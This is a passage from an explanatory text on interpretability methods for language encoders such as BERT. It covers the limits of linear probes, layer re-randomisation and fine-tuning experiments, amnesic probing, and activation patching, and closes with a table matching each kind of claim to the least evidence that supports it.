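Even a real gain at layer i shows only where the probe first succeeds. If layers 2 and 4 each prepare half of an answer and layer 6 combines the halves, a linear probe may show the whole gain at layer 6. Kunz and Kuhlmann add that information can skip layers through the residual connections, which would make gains between neighbouring layers harder to interpret.

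### Do high-scoring layers matter for learning a new task?

A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its layers. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, tested how much each layer of BERT helps with learning a new task. They kept the trained embeddings, randomized the weights of some layers and fine-tuned the whole network. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether a paragraph answers a question, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

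Tamkin and colleagues found that linear probes on the frozen encoder scored close to guessing in the first six layers on all three tasks. But keeping those six layers and re-randomising the rest gave large gains after fine-tuning. With plenty of data, the network could learn a substitute for the later layers that had scored well. Preserving a block of three early layers also generally helped more than preserving three late ones. They conclude that layers with high probe scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

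The benefit of each layer followed the probe scores much more closely when the network was fine-tuned on 500 examples than on 5,000 or 50,000. This makes sense if a small dataset leaves the network dependent on what it can already do. A claim that certain layers "matter" for a task is therefore incomplete without the number of fine-tuning examples.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that every layer of BERT did much better than chance at predicting the sentiment of film reviews, so the probes in this study may have underrated the lower layers. Redundancy between layers can also hide a layer's role. Re-randomising one layer at a time had little effect on performance, except on grammatical acceptability when it was the first layer, but shuffling the order of all the pretrained layers reduced performance almost to that of a randomly initialised model.

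Fadlon and Bar (2026), in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, ran a similar test on two decoder-only models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B. They re-randomised the upper layers and fine-tuned the models on three text tasks and on five tables of data, such as credit records, written out as sentences. On the text tasks, each additional pretrained layer generally helped, though performance on one task levelled off early. On the tables, keeping one or two pretrained layers worked about as well as keeping all of them.

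Here the probe scores agreed with the fine-tuning results, rising steadily with depth on text and staying almost flat on the tables. The agreement on tables is weak support for probing because, after fine-tuning on the full data, models with entirely random layers did nearly as well as pretrained ones, so pretraining could hardly have helped more at one depth than another. Pretraining helped on tables mainly with a few hundred examples.

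### Removing a property from a layer

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so these experiments can't show whether the pretrained encoder uses a property in its own predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this by removing the property from a layer and observing how the predictions change. If a linear probe with weights w separates nouns from other words, the removal is:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

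This deletes the part of the vector h that lies along w and leaves everything at right angles to it. Another direction may still distinguish nouns, so the researcher trains a new probe on the result and repeats the removal until probes do no better than guessing. The researcher then feeds the altered vectors into the rest of the network. If BERT still predicts masked words just as well, it was probably not using the distinction there. If its predictions get worse, it may have been using the distinction.

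This conclusion is tentative because removal is rarely that precise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the method depends on removing only the target property. For example, nouns tend to follow "the" and to name things, so removing a direction that separates nouns from other words may also remove some of that information. Deleting many directions would damage almost any layer, so a sensible control is to delete the same number of random directions and check that this does less harm. Linear removal can also leave behind information that only a non-linear computation could use.

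Removal tests whether the network needs a property. Activation patching tests whether the property is enough to produce a behaviour, by copying activity from one input to another. For example, the researcher can take a sentence with a plural subject and one with a singular subject, and move the singular vector h₂ along w until it matches the plural vector h₁ in that direction:

h₂′ = h₂ + ((w · h₁ − w · h₂) / ‖w‖²) w

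If BERT now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the direction found by the probe is enough to change which verb it predicts. An untrained version of BERT is little help in either test, because its predictions are already arbitrary. The useful comparison is with random directions in the pretrained encoder.

### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| Training made a property easier to read at layer k of this encoder | A lead over several untrained twins, with resampled test sentences and a layer chosen on other data |
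| This way of pretraining makes the property easier to read | The same result across several pretraining seeds |
| Training made no practical difference to the score | A confidence interval within a limit set in advance |
| Training discarded a property | Lower scores than the twin with several kinds of probe, at all positions |
| The gain comes from training on language | A lead over a model trained on meaningless labels |
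| The layer represents grammar separately from meaning | A lead over the twin on nonsense sentences, with probes trained on nonsense too |
| The property emerges at layer k | A gain over the layer below that is larger than the twin's, in several models |
| The layer helps with learning a new task | Worse results after re-randomising it and fine-tuning, at several data sizes |
| The encoder uses the property | Worse predictions after removing it than after removing random directions |
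| The property is enough to produce a behaviour | A matching change in behaviour after patching |
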